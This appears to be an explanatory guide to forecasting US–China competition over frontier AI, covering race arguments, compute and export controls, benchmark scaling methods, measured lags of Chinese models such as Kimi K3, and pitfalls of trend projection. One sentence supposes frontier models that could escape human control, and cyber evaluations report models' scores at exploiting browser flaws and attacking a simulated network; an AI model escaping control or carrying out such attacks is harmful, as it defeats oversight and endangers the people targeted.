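# How to reason about US–China competition over frontier AI when forecasting AI safety

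## What does a safety forecast need to know about the United States and China?

The United States and China are home to nearly all the companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The two countries compete over the models, the chips that train and run them, and their use in industry and war. A forecast of AI safety has to account for this competition because it affects how fast developers go, how much time they spend on testing and control, and how willing governments are to restrain them.

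American politicians usually cite the competition as a reason against restraint, arguing that China will win if the United States slows down. In September 2026, a group of House Democrats wanted to delay the autumn recess until Congress passed AI safeguards. Speaker Mike Johnson replied that if Congress rushed to regulate, "we will lose the race to China", and President Donald Trump said that "whoever wins AI wins" (CBS News, *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*). *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) collects similar statements from both parties, including Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's claim that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI systems whose goals do not quite match what people want.

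Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, shares the worry about China but draws a different conclusion. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he proposed pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he still ruled out a full stop, partly because he argued that authoritarian states must not build AI first. He thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead. Zilan Qian, a research scholar at the think tank GovAI, asked people in Washington in late 2026 how large a lead would be enough, and none of them had a clear answer.

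### The main actors

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google build the strongest American models, and xAI and Meta also compete. Executives of all five and the head of the chip designer Nvidia signed a voluntary White House safety accord in September 2026 (Hindustan Times, *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*). The leading Chinese developers are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (which makes the Kimi models), Alibaba (Qwen) and Z.ai (GLM). They are much smaller operations. DeepSeek, for example, had a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025, by Qian's figures.

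The US government's main tool against China is export controls, which are US and allied limits on selling China advanced chips and the machines that make them. The Chinese government matters more than the US government as a source of money. Scott Alexander observes in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* that American technology giants can pay for enormous data centres themselves, whereas the Chinese government would have to lead a build-out on that scale. Forecasting America's pace therefore largely means predicting what a few companies will do, while China's pace depends more on the state.

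### The claims inside the argument

"If we slow down, China will win" sounds like one prediction. It is at least six claims, and someone could accept several of them and reject the rest:

1. Chinese models are now close enough behind American ones that a slowdown could cost the United States its lead.
2. They will still be that close when AI becomes dangerous or strategically decisive.
3. China is trying to build the kind of AI that will matter at that point.
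4. China would press on if the United States held back.
5. Racing ahead is no more likely than slowing down to end in war or in attacks on AI projects.
6. A Chinese lead would do more harm than the accidents and misuse that a slowdown could prevent.

Benchmarks measure only the present gap, and China has trailed by months on the general ones that Qian cites. The gap when decisive AI arrives also depends on the arrival date. Alexander expects China to compete seriously on computing power from about 2035 and probably to pull well ahead after that, so an American lead that looks safe if decisive AI arrives in 2028 may be gone if it arrives in 2038. A small lead might also compound into a huge one once AI systems do most of the work of improving AI. Arbel and Tokson doubt this because they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and power, which would let a follower catch up soon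 after its own systems reach the same stage.

Alexander describes China's strategy as "fast follow". China accepts models one or two years behind America's, works on its own chip industry, and concentrates on using AI widely. He thinks most Chinese leaders do not believe in superintelligence, with DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, as a notable exception. If he is right, an American pause would not hand superintelligence to a rival already racing to build it. A pause would still carry risk, because China would eventually overtake America if it kept improving its models.

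The evidence on how China would respond to American restraint is limited and mixed. The newsletter writer Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, which called Amodei's proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development. This reaction is weak evidence of how China would respond to restraint, because Amodei also wanted to keep the export controls, and a Chinese reader could reasonably object to those alone. Alexander describes a debate in China about whether the country is in a position to put safety first, and suggests that visible American caution might strengthen those who favour doing so.

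The risk of conflict complicates the usual advice to make the lead as large as possible. A larger lead gives more time for safety work, but it may also frighten the other side. Arbel and Tokson warn that a state which saw its rival close to a weapon that could neutralise its defences might prefer to strike first, perhaps with nuclear weapons. Stefan Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, thinks Amodei has left questions unanswered, including how China would react to an overwhelming American advantage.

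People disagree most deeply about how harmful a Chinese lead would be. Bauschard accepts that the United States cannot just stop while China continues, but he asks how a marginal advantage in models would turn into military domination. ChinaTalk's *AI Race* argues for competing. It says that AI has no finish line and that even a short-lived difference in capability can have long-term consequences, so the United States must at least stay ahead. Arbel and Tokson also see no finish line, but they conclude that a temporary lead is worth little because the other side soon catches up. The disagreement depends on whether a country could use a brief lead to do something permanent, such as disabling its rival. Arbel and Tokson concede that this would count as winning, and say that anyone who has it in mind should call it a war of domination. As *counter considerations on ai arms races* notes, people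 have long used the word "race" without making clear whether they meant world domination or ordinary economic competition.

A little algebra shows how the claims fit together. Let *p* be the chance that China leads when AI becomes decisive, and *H* the harm if it does. Let *q* be the chance of a catastrophe from unsafe AI, and *D* the damage. Leaving war aside, slowing down is worthwhile if

(fall in *q*) × *D* > (rise in *p*) × *H*.

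Suppose, with invented numbers, that a slowdown would cut the probability of catastrophe, *q*, from 8% to 5% and raise the probability of a Chinese lead, *p*, from 10% to 20%. Slowing down is then the better choice if the catastrophe would be more than 10 ÷ 3, or about 3.3, times as bad as a Chinese lead. Only the changes in *q* and *p* matter here, so the 10% chance that China takes the lead even without a slowdown is not an argument against slowing down.

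The size of the slowdown matters just as much. Alexander estimates that the safety rules under discussion in 2025 would add 1–2% to the cost of training a model, which would shrink a tenfold American advantage to about 9.8-fold. A year-long halt would shrink it far more.

### Leading in what?

Alexander separates the competition into three layers, and the gap between the United States and China looks different in each. The bottom layer is compute, the computing power (mostly specialised chips) that companies use to train and run AI models. The models themselves are the middle layer, and the top layer is their applications, from web search to factories and weapons.

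How far China is behind the United States depends on whether we compare compute or models. The American advantage is widest in compute. Alexander put American compute at about ten times China's total in late 2025, and SiliconANGLE (2026) quoted Amodei's judgement that China was several years behind in producing frontier chips in quantity. Chinese models are only months behind by most benchmarks, partly because ideas and techniques spread between the countries faster than the capacity to make chips.

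China may be ahead in applying AI. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) describes the United States as betting that the most capable models will bring lasting strategic advantage, and China as betting that wide adoption and the integration of AI into physical systems will count for more. The Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* argues that China may already be years ahead in deployment, citing its use of AI in manufacturing, ports, power grids and hospitals. A lead in deployment is harder to check than a benchmark score, and Qian warns that many accounts of Chinese strength treat government ambitions as achievements, or a few striking examples as typical of the whole country.

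Leading in any one layer does not guarantee military strength. In Alexander's sketch of the Chinese plan, America has the better model but uses it to answer questions in a data centre, while China uses its slightly worse one to fly drones and guide missiles. Even a very large lead in models might not cancel a nuclear deterrent. Arbel and Tokson point out that many of China's nuclear systems are not networked, so they are largely out of reach of cyberattack.

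For a safety forecast, the model layer usually matters most, because the first systems that could escape human control or help someone build a biological weapon will probably be frontier models. Qian asks whether each of the advantages people credit to China could change the outcome of a slowdown. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of what China consumes, and spare power is of little use without advanced chips. She is similarly doubtful about talent, because of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025.

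How much the other layers matter depends on whether superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, is near. If it is, a year's lead in models could matter more than having many well-run factories, though the factories may well decide the outcome if superintelligence is decades away. In American government documents, "Super Intelligence" may refer to something as ordinary as a chatbot, because on 29 September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to use the term in place of "artificial intelligence" in their communications. The order, which Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* reprints, changes little besides the name. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* explains that the new term covers the same technologies as the existing legal definition of AI.

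### Three ways to forecast

Trend extrapolation means fitting a curve to past data and extending it. If the best Chinese model trailed the best American one by ten months at one measurement and by eight a year later, a straight line through those two points would put the gap at six months one year after the second measurement and at zero after four years. The method suits quantities that people measure often, over periods short enough for the underlying causes to stay much the same. It cannot predict a break in the trend, such as one caused by a new rule on chip sales.

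A mechanism-based forecast starts from causes, such as computing power. Alexander reports projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, of how much computing power each country would add in 2026. The United States would add 31 times as much as China if there were no smuggling, 10 times as much with smuggling at its usual rate, and about twice as much if Washington allowed sales of advanced chips to China. He equates a tenfold advantage with a lead of one to two years. If each further factor of ten adds the same lead, a 31-fold advantage corresponds to roughly one and a half to three years, and a twofold one to about four to seven months. The conversion is rough, and the ratios cover only one year's new chips, so the total stock would shift more slowly. But forecasters can use this method to estimate the effect of a policy change, which they can't do with a trend line.

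Rare events such as wars have no trend to extrapolate, and their causes are too tangled to model with much confidence. Analysts then turn to a base rate, which is how often an outcome occurred in a set of comparable past cases, called the reference class. For example, they might estimate whether a technological leader will keep its lead by checking how often past leaders did. Arbel and Tokson mention two leads that lasted for decades, in stealth aircraft and in the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. They also describe two that were lost. OpenAI overtook Google using the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which Google had published. DeepSeek then released a rival to OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, four months after o1 came out. Two of the four leads lasted, so the base rate is 50%, but it is zero among the AI cases and 100% among the hardware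 cases. Four hand-picked examples can't establish the true rate, but they show how much a base rate depends on the choice of reference class.

### Why the forecast should depend on policy

A forecast that China is about to overtake the United States may change what both countries do. The day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the new president that America must win "the AI war". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* treats the advertisement as part of a longer effort by AI companies to promote the idea of a race. Arbel and Tokson argue that talk of a race can be self-fulfilling. Each country sees the other's investment as a threat and invests more in response. Scholars of international relations call this pattern the security dilemma.

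A forecast about the US lead over China can also turn out wrong because people believe it. A forecast that the lead will shrink might alarm Washington into tightening export controls, and the lead would then grow. If the forecast is for a comfortable lead, Washington might feel confident enough to sell China more chips, which would shrink the lead.

Forecasters can deal with much of this by stating the policy along with the prediction. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that China has a 5% chance of leading in 2030 if export controls hold and a 30% chance if Washington lifts them, and that the two policies are equally likely. The overall chance is 17.5%, which is of little use to an official choosing between the policies. The two conditional figures show how much the choice changes China's odds, and they remain valid whichever policy Washington chooses. A useful forecast about a slowdown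 likewise specifies how long it lasts, which companies take part and what happens to chip sales in the meantime, then gives separate odds for the case where China also slows down and the case where it does not.

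## How far behind the American frontier are China's best models?

Broad estimates from 2026 mostly put China's best models four to nine months behind the best American ones. Narrower comparisons produced very different results. In July, a Chinese model came first on one popular coding test. A week later, the leading American models scored more than twice as high as that model on a hard cyber test. Much of the disagreement comes from how analysts convert test scores into a measure of capability, and that measure into a lag in months.

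### From test scores to one scale

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Averaging a model's percentages across benchmarks is a poor guide to its overall ability, because five extra points on a very hard test may mean more than twenty on an easy one, and few models take every test. Many analysts therefore borrow item response theory, which psychologists developed to estimate the ability of students and the difficulty of exam questions from the same set of results. The basic formula is

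P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − δ)))

where P is the chance that a model succeeds at a task, θ is the model's ability, δ is the task's difficulty, and a is the slope, which sets how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty of the task succeeds half the time. Analysts use a computer to find the abilities and difficulties that together best reproduce all the observed scores.

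The blogger scaling01 (2026) explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that the research organisation Epoch AI builds its Epoch Capabilities Index by estimating a difficulty and a slope for each benchmark. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, uses a simpler version of this method in which every task has the same slope. Its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI, 2026) gave equal weight to cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

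On CAISI's scale, a lead of 400 points means tenfold odds of solving any given task. (Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 50% chance is odds of 1 and a 90% chance is odds of 9.) OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. The difference of 460 points multiplies the odds by 10^(460/400), or about 14. What this means in practice depends on how hard the task is:

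| Chance that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves the task | Chance that GPT-5.5 solves it |
|---|---|
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 93% |
| 90% | 99% |

The same difference in ability produces a gap of 51 percentage points on the hardest of these tasks and only nine on the easiest, so two models can score about the same on an easy benchmark even when one is far more capable. CAISI's results fit this pattern. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both scored 96% on a set of high-school competition mathematics problems. On PortBench, an unpublished test that involves rewriting software tools in another programming language, GPT-5.5 scored 78% and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44%.

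A single ability score does not distinguish a model that is mediocre at everything from one that is excellent at mathematics and poor at cyber tasks. It is also less precise than it looks. Epoch AI gave DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, a score of 144.6, with a confidence interval from 141.0 to 147.2. Epoch AI estimates that American frontier models have gained about 14 points a year on this index since late 2024. At that rate, the interval covers more than five months of progress.

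### Looking backward and looking forward

The backward-looking gap is how long ago the leader had the capability that the follower has now. CAISI put this gap at eight months because it found that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. The 460-point difference from GPT-5.5 matters instead for the forward-looking gap, which is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current capability.

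The backward-looking and forward-looking gaps can differ a lot. Suppose an American company releases a model in January that scores 100 and another in July that scores 130. A Chinese company's July model scores 100, so the backward-looking gap is six months. If Chinese developers reach 130 by November, the forward-looking gap is only four months, but if they need until the following May, it is ten. In July, forecasters can roughly measure the backward-looking gap, but they have to predict the forward-looking one.

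As scaling01 notes, people usually mean the backward-looking gap, but the forward-looking gap is a better measure of how long the United States could stand still before China caught up. In July 2026 scaling01 put the backward-looking gap at four to five months on Epoch's scale. By extending a trend line through Chinese scores, scaling01 also estimated that Chinese models would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview in March 2027. That is 11 months after Anthropic announced the model but a little under eight months after scaling01 made the estimate in mid-July, so a forward-looking figure should specify a starting date as well as a target.

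The amount of progress made in a month also varies. At 14 points a year, American models gain about 8 points in seven months. Models without the step-by-step reasoning that OpenAI introduced in 2024 improved by only 6 points a year, or 3.5 in seven months. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points. Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, so their lag is a fair proxy for China's. Four months is well below the seven that Chinese models have averaged since 2023, but 8 points is about what the frontier used to gain in seven months. The gap may therefore have shrunk in months without shrinking in capability.

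### Why the measures disagree

Epoch AI's index has the longest record. Every model at its frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. CAISI's estimate of eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro is close to that average. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) rated GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, level with GPT-5.2, which came out six months earlier, in December.

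Stanford University's AI Index put the American lead at 2.7% in March 2026, which sounds far smaller. The figure comes from Arena, a site where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into chess-style ratings, and a percentage difference between such ratings means very little because the zero point is arbitrary. If the leader's rating were 1,500, a 2.7% lead would be about 40 points, and voters would prefer the leader's answer about 56% of the time. Adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating would cut the lead to 1.6% with the same votes. Voters also ask many questions that either model can answer well, and votes on these are weak evidence of which model could do a week of difficult research.

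Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, combines benchmark scores into an index from 0 to 100, using weights chosen by its staff. By scaling01's count, 58% of the weight in July 2026 went to agentic tasks, in which a model takes a series of actions, and to short coding problems. The index doesn't account for how hard each benchmark is, so scaling01 treats it as a measure of everyday usefulness, on which Chinese models do well, rather than of general capability.

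The choice of measure also affects whether the gap appears to be growing. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* pointed out in the spring that CAISI's chart showed a widening gap while the Artificial Analysis index showed a fairly steady one. The index's ceiling of 100 could explain part of the difference, because a leader near the top has less room to improve. But scaling01 corrected for the ceiling and still found that Moonshot and Z.ai had reached faster peak rates of improvement on the index than their American rivals. The choice of tests probably explains more of the difference than the ceiling does.

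Estimates of how far DeepSeek V4 Pro lags depend on the benchmarks used. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, CAISI found the model roughly level with American models about two months old, but CAISI's own estimate of the gap was eight months. DeepSeek's technical paper put it at three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. The model did worst on tests that DeepSeek had not reported, including PortBench and a cyber benchmark, as well as a partly private set of abstract reasoning puzzles. It solved 46% of the puzzles, against 63% for Anthropic's Opus 4.6. CAISI had committed to its list of benchmarks beforehand, so it could not have picked them because DeepSeek did badly on them.

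### The case of Kimi K3

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. It had 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers set during training), nearly twice as many as DeepSeek's V4. It topped Arena's ranking for front-end coding (building the visible part of websites), and Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported that it had "all but erased" the American lead. According to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argued that China had caught up and that K3 had overturned the conventional wisdom that China was six to eight months behind.

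Benchmark results supported this view. K3 ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index, behind Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored just below Fable 5, which was 37 days old, and above Opus 4.8, which was 49 days old, so the backward-looking gap was 1.2 to 1.6 months. Moonshot also published results on 35 benchmarks, and K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. However, 24 of the 35 tested vision or agentic work. None tested cyber, biology or very long documents, and few tested serious mathematics.

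K3 looked older on Epoch's scale. Using preliminary results, scaling01 calculated a score of 155.5, between those of two OpenAI models released 4.4 and 5.3 months before it. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi put it at least four months behind and probably six, and said it fell exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models. He quotes Dean Ball, an OpenAI employee and former White House official, who thought K3 was about as good at agentic coding as the best public models of early 2026. Ball works for a competitor, but he also called K3 a very good model and said distillation could not explain away its performance. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated a gap of about eight months, looking only at pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text.

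Cyber tests produced the clearest evidence of a gap. A week after the announcement, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported results from two of them. One of them, ExploitBench, developed at Carnegie Mellon University, scores how far a model gets towards exploiting each of 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser. K3 scored 32%, and GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model at cyber tasks, scored 24%. The leading American models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The American models achieved the most serious outcome on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks, while K3 did not achieve it on any.

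The evaluators also ran K3 against a simulated company network with about 20 machines, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten attempts, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. K3 completed the whole attack once, whereas the two most reliable models had completed it six and seven times. The network had no active defenders and was deliberately built with a way in, which makes it easier to attack than most real targets.

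These results can't be converted precisely into a lag in months. The evaluators' overall cyber score for K3 had an unusually wide margin of error because it came from ExploitBench alone. ExploitBench scores can also shift between runs, since CAISI had given GLM-5.2 only 21% on the same benchmark earlier in July. As a rough lower bound, K3 was more than two months behind on this kind of task, because GPT-5.5, which CAISI had already tested by the start of May, scored 41% in that earlier round. The 76% average suggests that the gap to the leaders was much larger than that.

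Chinese models don't always trail furthest in cyber. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be four months behind the American frontier on cyber tasks and six months behind overall. The difficulty and length of a task seem to matter more. Thezvi reports that the UK institute found open-weight models four to seven months behind, down from six to ten a year earlier. The gaps were smaller on narrow tasks and larger on long attacks. CAISI found a similar pattern in November 2025 with an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, which scored 93% to GPT-5's 92% on one mathematics test but solved only 40% of the tasks on a cyber benchmark where GPT-5 solved 74%.

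### Which way the errors run

Published estimates of the gap probably understate the American lead, because analysts can usually test only released models. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. Chinese companies have unreleased models too, but scaling01 thinks American companies test theirs much more thoroughly for safety, which could add about a month to the true gap. In July scaling01 also suspected that Anthropic and OpenAI were holding back their strongest models because the legal position on releasing them was unclear.

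Tuning to public tests is another reason for suspicion. Even without training on the answers, a developer can benefit by concentrating on the kinds of task that benchmarks reward, or by running every test at maximum effort, as Moonshot did with K3. But American companies have the same incentives. SPAR's *Close, But How Close?* (2026), a project from an AI safety research programme, compared 194 developer-reported scores with independent results for the same models and tests. The developers' figures were 5 percentage points higher on average, and the difference in this excess between American and Chinese companies was not statistically significant. If both sides exaggerate equally, the gap between their reported scores stays about right. SPAR also found that the measured gap ranged from 1.4% to 6.8% depending on the method, so the choice of method could matter as much as exaggeration.

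Private tests keep developers from tuning their models to the questions, which is why Max Fenkell of Scale AI argues in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* that governments need their own. (CAISSI is CAISI's new name.) However, outsiders cannot check private tests. The Decoder suspects that CAISI has a political agenda, and a US government agency has an obvious interest in the result. CAISI's figures are still credible, because Epoch AI's average is similar and DeepSeek itself conceded a gap of several months.

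Evaluators may also fail to elicit Chinese models' best performance. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics, scores were 5–10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai had written for the purpose. CAISI used the prompt, followed the developers' recommended settings and reproduced some of their published scores, so it avoided the worst of this problem. But it ran most agentic tests with one standard set of tools and a fixed budget of tokens, the small chunks of text that models read and write. A model that reasons at length could run out of tokens before it finishes, and users found that K3 used especially many.

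UK AISI and CAISI switched off the outer layer of safeguards on the American models to measure their full ability, which is the right choice for comparing what the two countries' developers can build. But a criminal using the public versions would face those safeguards, while K3's own safeguards never stopped it from attempting a cyber task. For someone looking for help with an attack, the practical gap between American and Chinese models was therefore smaller than the gap in their scores.

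Most estimates leave out cost. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on tasks that both had solved. The Chinese model was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. K3 had a smaller advantage, with a price per token only modestly below that of Opus and GPT-5.6 Sol, and it cost more to run than Fable 5 on one word-puzzle test. An efficient model is very useful to a country with fewer chips because it can run more copies, but K3 shows that a model with good scores is not always cheap to run.

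### The latest estimates

Two reports from autumn 2026 seem to contradict each other. On 5 October Bloomberg Intelligence put the American lead at a record low of 3%, down from 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). Bloomberg used LiveBench, a set of questions and puzzles on which DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model 83.4. On 27 November Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) reported the latest Artificial Analysis scores as 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which puts the Chinese model 28% behind.

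The difference between the reports overstates how much ground China lost in eight weeks, because they used different tests, Artificial Analysis had recently changed its method in a way that slightly hurt Chinese models, and Fable 5.2 was new. Release dates alone can change the rankings a lot. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 fell from third place on Artificial Analysis in July to ninth by mid-September because American companies had released newer models. The lead among Chinese companies also changes quickly. Colville's *AI Safety & Xi Jinping Thought* noted that the phone maker Xiaomi took first place among open-weight models on the same index on 22 September, and Moonshot had regained it by late November.

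Estimates in months have been steadier. When Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) asked how such a small model could match the leading public American ones, and whether the results were real. According to Tom's Hardware, Epoch AI later put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. Tom's Hardware suggested that the gap could widen to nine months, but it based this on tighter limits on chips and distillation, not on new measurements.

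A sensible central estimate for December 2026 is that China's best public model matches the best American public model from about seven months earlier, though a gap of anywhere from four to ten months would be unsurprising. The gap between the two countries' best internal models is probably a month or two longer. The lower end of the four-to-ten-month range is reasonable for forecasts about ordinary office or coding work, but the upper end is better for forecasts about long autonomous tasks, such as AI research or complex cyberattacks.

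## What can be learned by projecting the gap forward?

In July 2026 scaling01 extended the trends on two indices, using models from the same period for both. The projected trends implied that Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index, but never on Epoch AI's. Projections like these are more useful for estimating when China will match a particular American model than for predicting when it will take the lead.

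### Fitting the lines

To project the gap forward, an analyst plots the scores of each country's record-setting models on an index against their release dates, then fits a trend line to each country's scores. scaling01 used straight lines on Epoch's index, which has no maximum, and S-shaped curves on the Artificial Analysis index, which runs from 0 to 100.

The backward-looking gap is the horizontal distance between the two lines, which was 6.1 months on Epoch's index and 2.9 months on the Artificial Analysis index. Comparing Kimi K3 directly with the American models just above and below it gave gaps of about 5.3 and 1.5 months respectively, so K3 was somewhat ahead of the Chinese trend on both indexes. Fitted lines reduce the effect of when models happened to be released, but they can also hide a real change of pace.

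With straight lines, the rest is simple algebra. Let *G* be the current gap in points, *b* the points that the leader gains each year, and *d* the points that the follower gains. Then, in years:

- backward-looking gap = *G* / *b*
- forward-looking gap = *G* / *d*
- time until the follower takes the lead = *G* / (*d* − *b*), provided that *d* is larger than *b*

Suppose the gap is 8 points and both sides gain 14 points a year. Both time gaps are about seven months, and the follower never takes the lead. If the follower gains 16 points a year instead, the forward-looking gap shrinks only to six months, but the follower takes the lead in four years. At 18 points a year, it takes the lead in two. Small errors in the slopes therefore change the forward-looking gap by only a month or two, but they can change the projected crossover from two years away to never.

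Real slopes are at least this uncertain. On Epoch's index, scaling01 estimated that Anthropic was gaining 25 points a year with Mythos Preview included and 18 without it. That one model's score was itself an estimate, converted from Anthropic's own version of the index.

Chinese models are forecast to match Mythos Preview's estimated score of 161 in March 2027, with a 90% confidence band from 28 December 2026 to 18 June 2027, or 8.7 to 14.4 months after Anthropic announced the model. This band covers only the uncertainty in the Chinese trend line and treats 161 as exact, although the 90% interval for that score ran from 158 to 166. At 14 points a year, a true score of 166 would delay the date by about four months, and a score of 158 would bring it forward by two and a half.

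Lines fitted to a single company's models gave earlier dates of 23 December 2026 for Moonshot and 31 December for Z.ai, both just under nine months after the announcement. These central dates are inconsistent with the March date for China as a whole, because China's best model is always at least as good as Moonshot's best. The difference of more than two months comes from which models each line was fitted to.

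### Why the two indices disagreed

A scale with a maximum can make two countries seem to converge when they are not converging. Suppose both improve at the same steady pace, with the follower always exactly one year behind, and scores flatten out as they approach 100:

| Year | Leader's score | Follower's score | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 27 | 23 |
| 2 | 73 | 50 | 23 |
| 3 | 88 | 73 | 15 |
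| 4 | 95 | 88 | 7 |

A straight line through the last three score gaps reaches zero before year 5, yet the follower is still a full year behind. The lag in months avoids this distortion, because stretching or squeezing the scale preserves the order of the scores and so doesn't change the date when the leader had the follower's current score. But rescaling does change the shape of both curves, and therefore where a forecaster will think they are heading.

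Percentage gaps are especially easy to misuse in projections. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) compares the 2.7% American lead with gaps of 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points in May 2023. The 2.7% is a difference between Arena ratings, which have no natural zero, so a trend line from the older figures to the newer one would be meaningless.

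scaling01's curves allow for the ceiling, so the late-2027 crossover probably owes more to the choice of tests. Using models that had scores on both indices, scaling01 derived a formula for converting one score into the other, and it predicted 158.3 for K3 on Epoch's index, against the 155.5 calculated from preliminary results. K3 did almost three points worse on Epoch's mix of tests than its Artificial Analysis score implied, which is more than two months of progress at 14 points a year, although the difference was within the margin of error.

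Håvard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment put Chinese models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones, according to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* (June 2026). Someone projecting from public tests alone would start with about half the gap found on private tests.

Keeping the same tests for years does not solve the problem. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) argues that every benchmark is a product of its era, and that it is a mistake to measure all past models with a single set of benchmarks. Old models all score near zero on a hard new test, and new models all score near the maximum on an old one, so neither set of scores shows much about how fast anyone is improving.

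The choice of companies can also reverse a forecast. On the Artificial Analysis index, scaling01 projected that Moonshot would pass Anthropic in February 2027, months before the national trend lines crossed, and Google was already behind the Chinese leaders. On Epoch's index, Anthropic had the steepest trend line and no Chinese company caught up. As scaling01 acknowledges, focusing on the fastest-growing Chinese companies also introduces bias. Some companies' risky bets will succeed in any given year, and a forecaster who selects those companies afterwards is assuming that their luck will continue.

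### How the projections have done so far

In July, scaling01 wrote that later Chinese releases would show whether K3 was a real break in the Artificial Analysis trend or an outlier. It now looks more like an outlier, because K3 soon fell in the rankings and the American lead on the index had reached 38% by late November (65 points to 47, neither close to the ceiling). In June, Hindustan Times had put Fable 5 only about 17% ahead of GLM-5.2, then the most capable Chinese model.

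The two leads are not strictly comparable, because Artificial Analysis changed its method in between and added a measure of how often models make things up. But the change hurt Chinese models only slightly, according to Tom's Hardware, so it probably explains only part of the difference. Scoring the July and November models on the same version of the index would test this.

The projections on Epoch's index have not resolved yet, but the evidence so far is consistent with them. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry measured GLM-5.3's lag at six to seven months, close to the 6.1 months between the fitted lines, but did so on a version of the index made up of cyber tests.

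Straight-line projections from recent measurements of the gap have been inaccurate. Bloomberg Intelligence measured an American lead of 9% in May and 6% in June, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). Extending that trend would have put the two countries level in August, but the lead was still about 3% in October.

Another extrapolation used poorly chosen start and end points. Srinivas Padmanabhuni, chief technology officer of the company AiEnsured, said in July that "what took 10 months now takes four" and that the gap would soon disappear, a prediction too vague to score. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* quoted him alongside the UK AI Security Institute's estimates of the gap, which were six to ten months for 2025 and four to seven for 2026. He seems to have compared the top of the first range with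 the bottom of the second. The midpoints fell from 8 months to 5.5. If that took a year, a straight line would reach zero in about autumn 2028.

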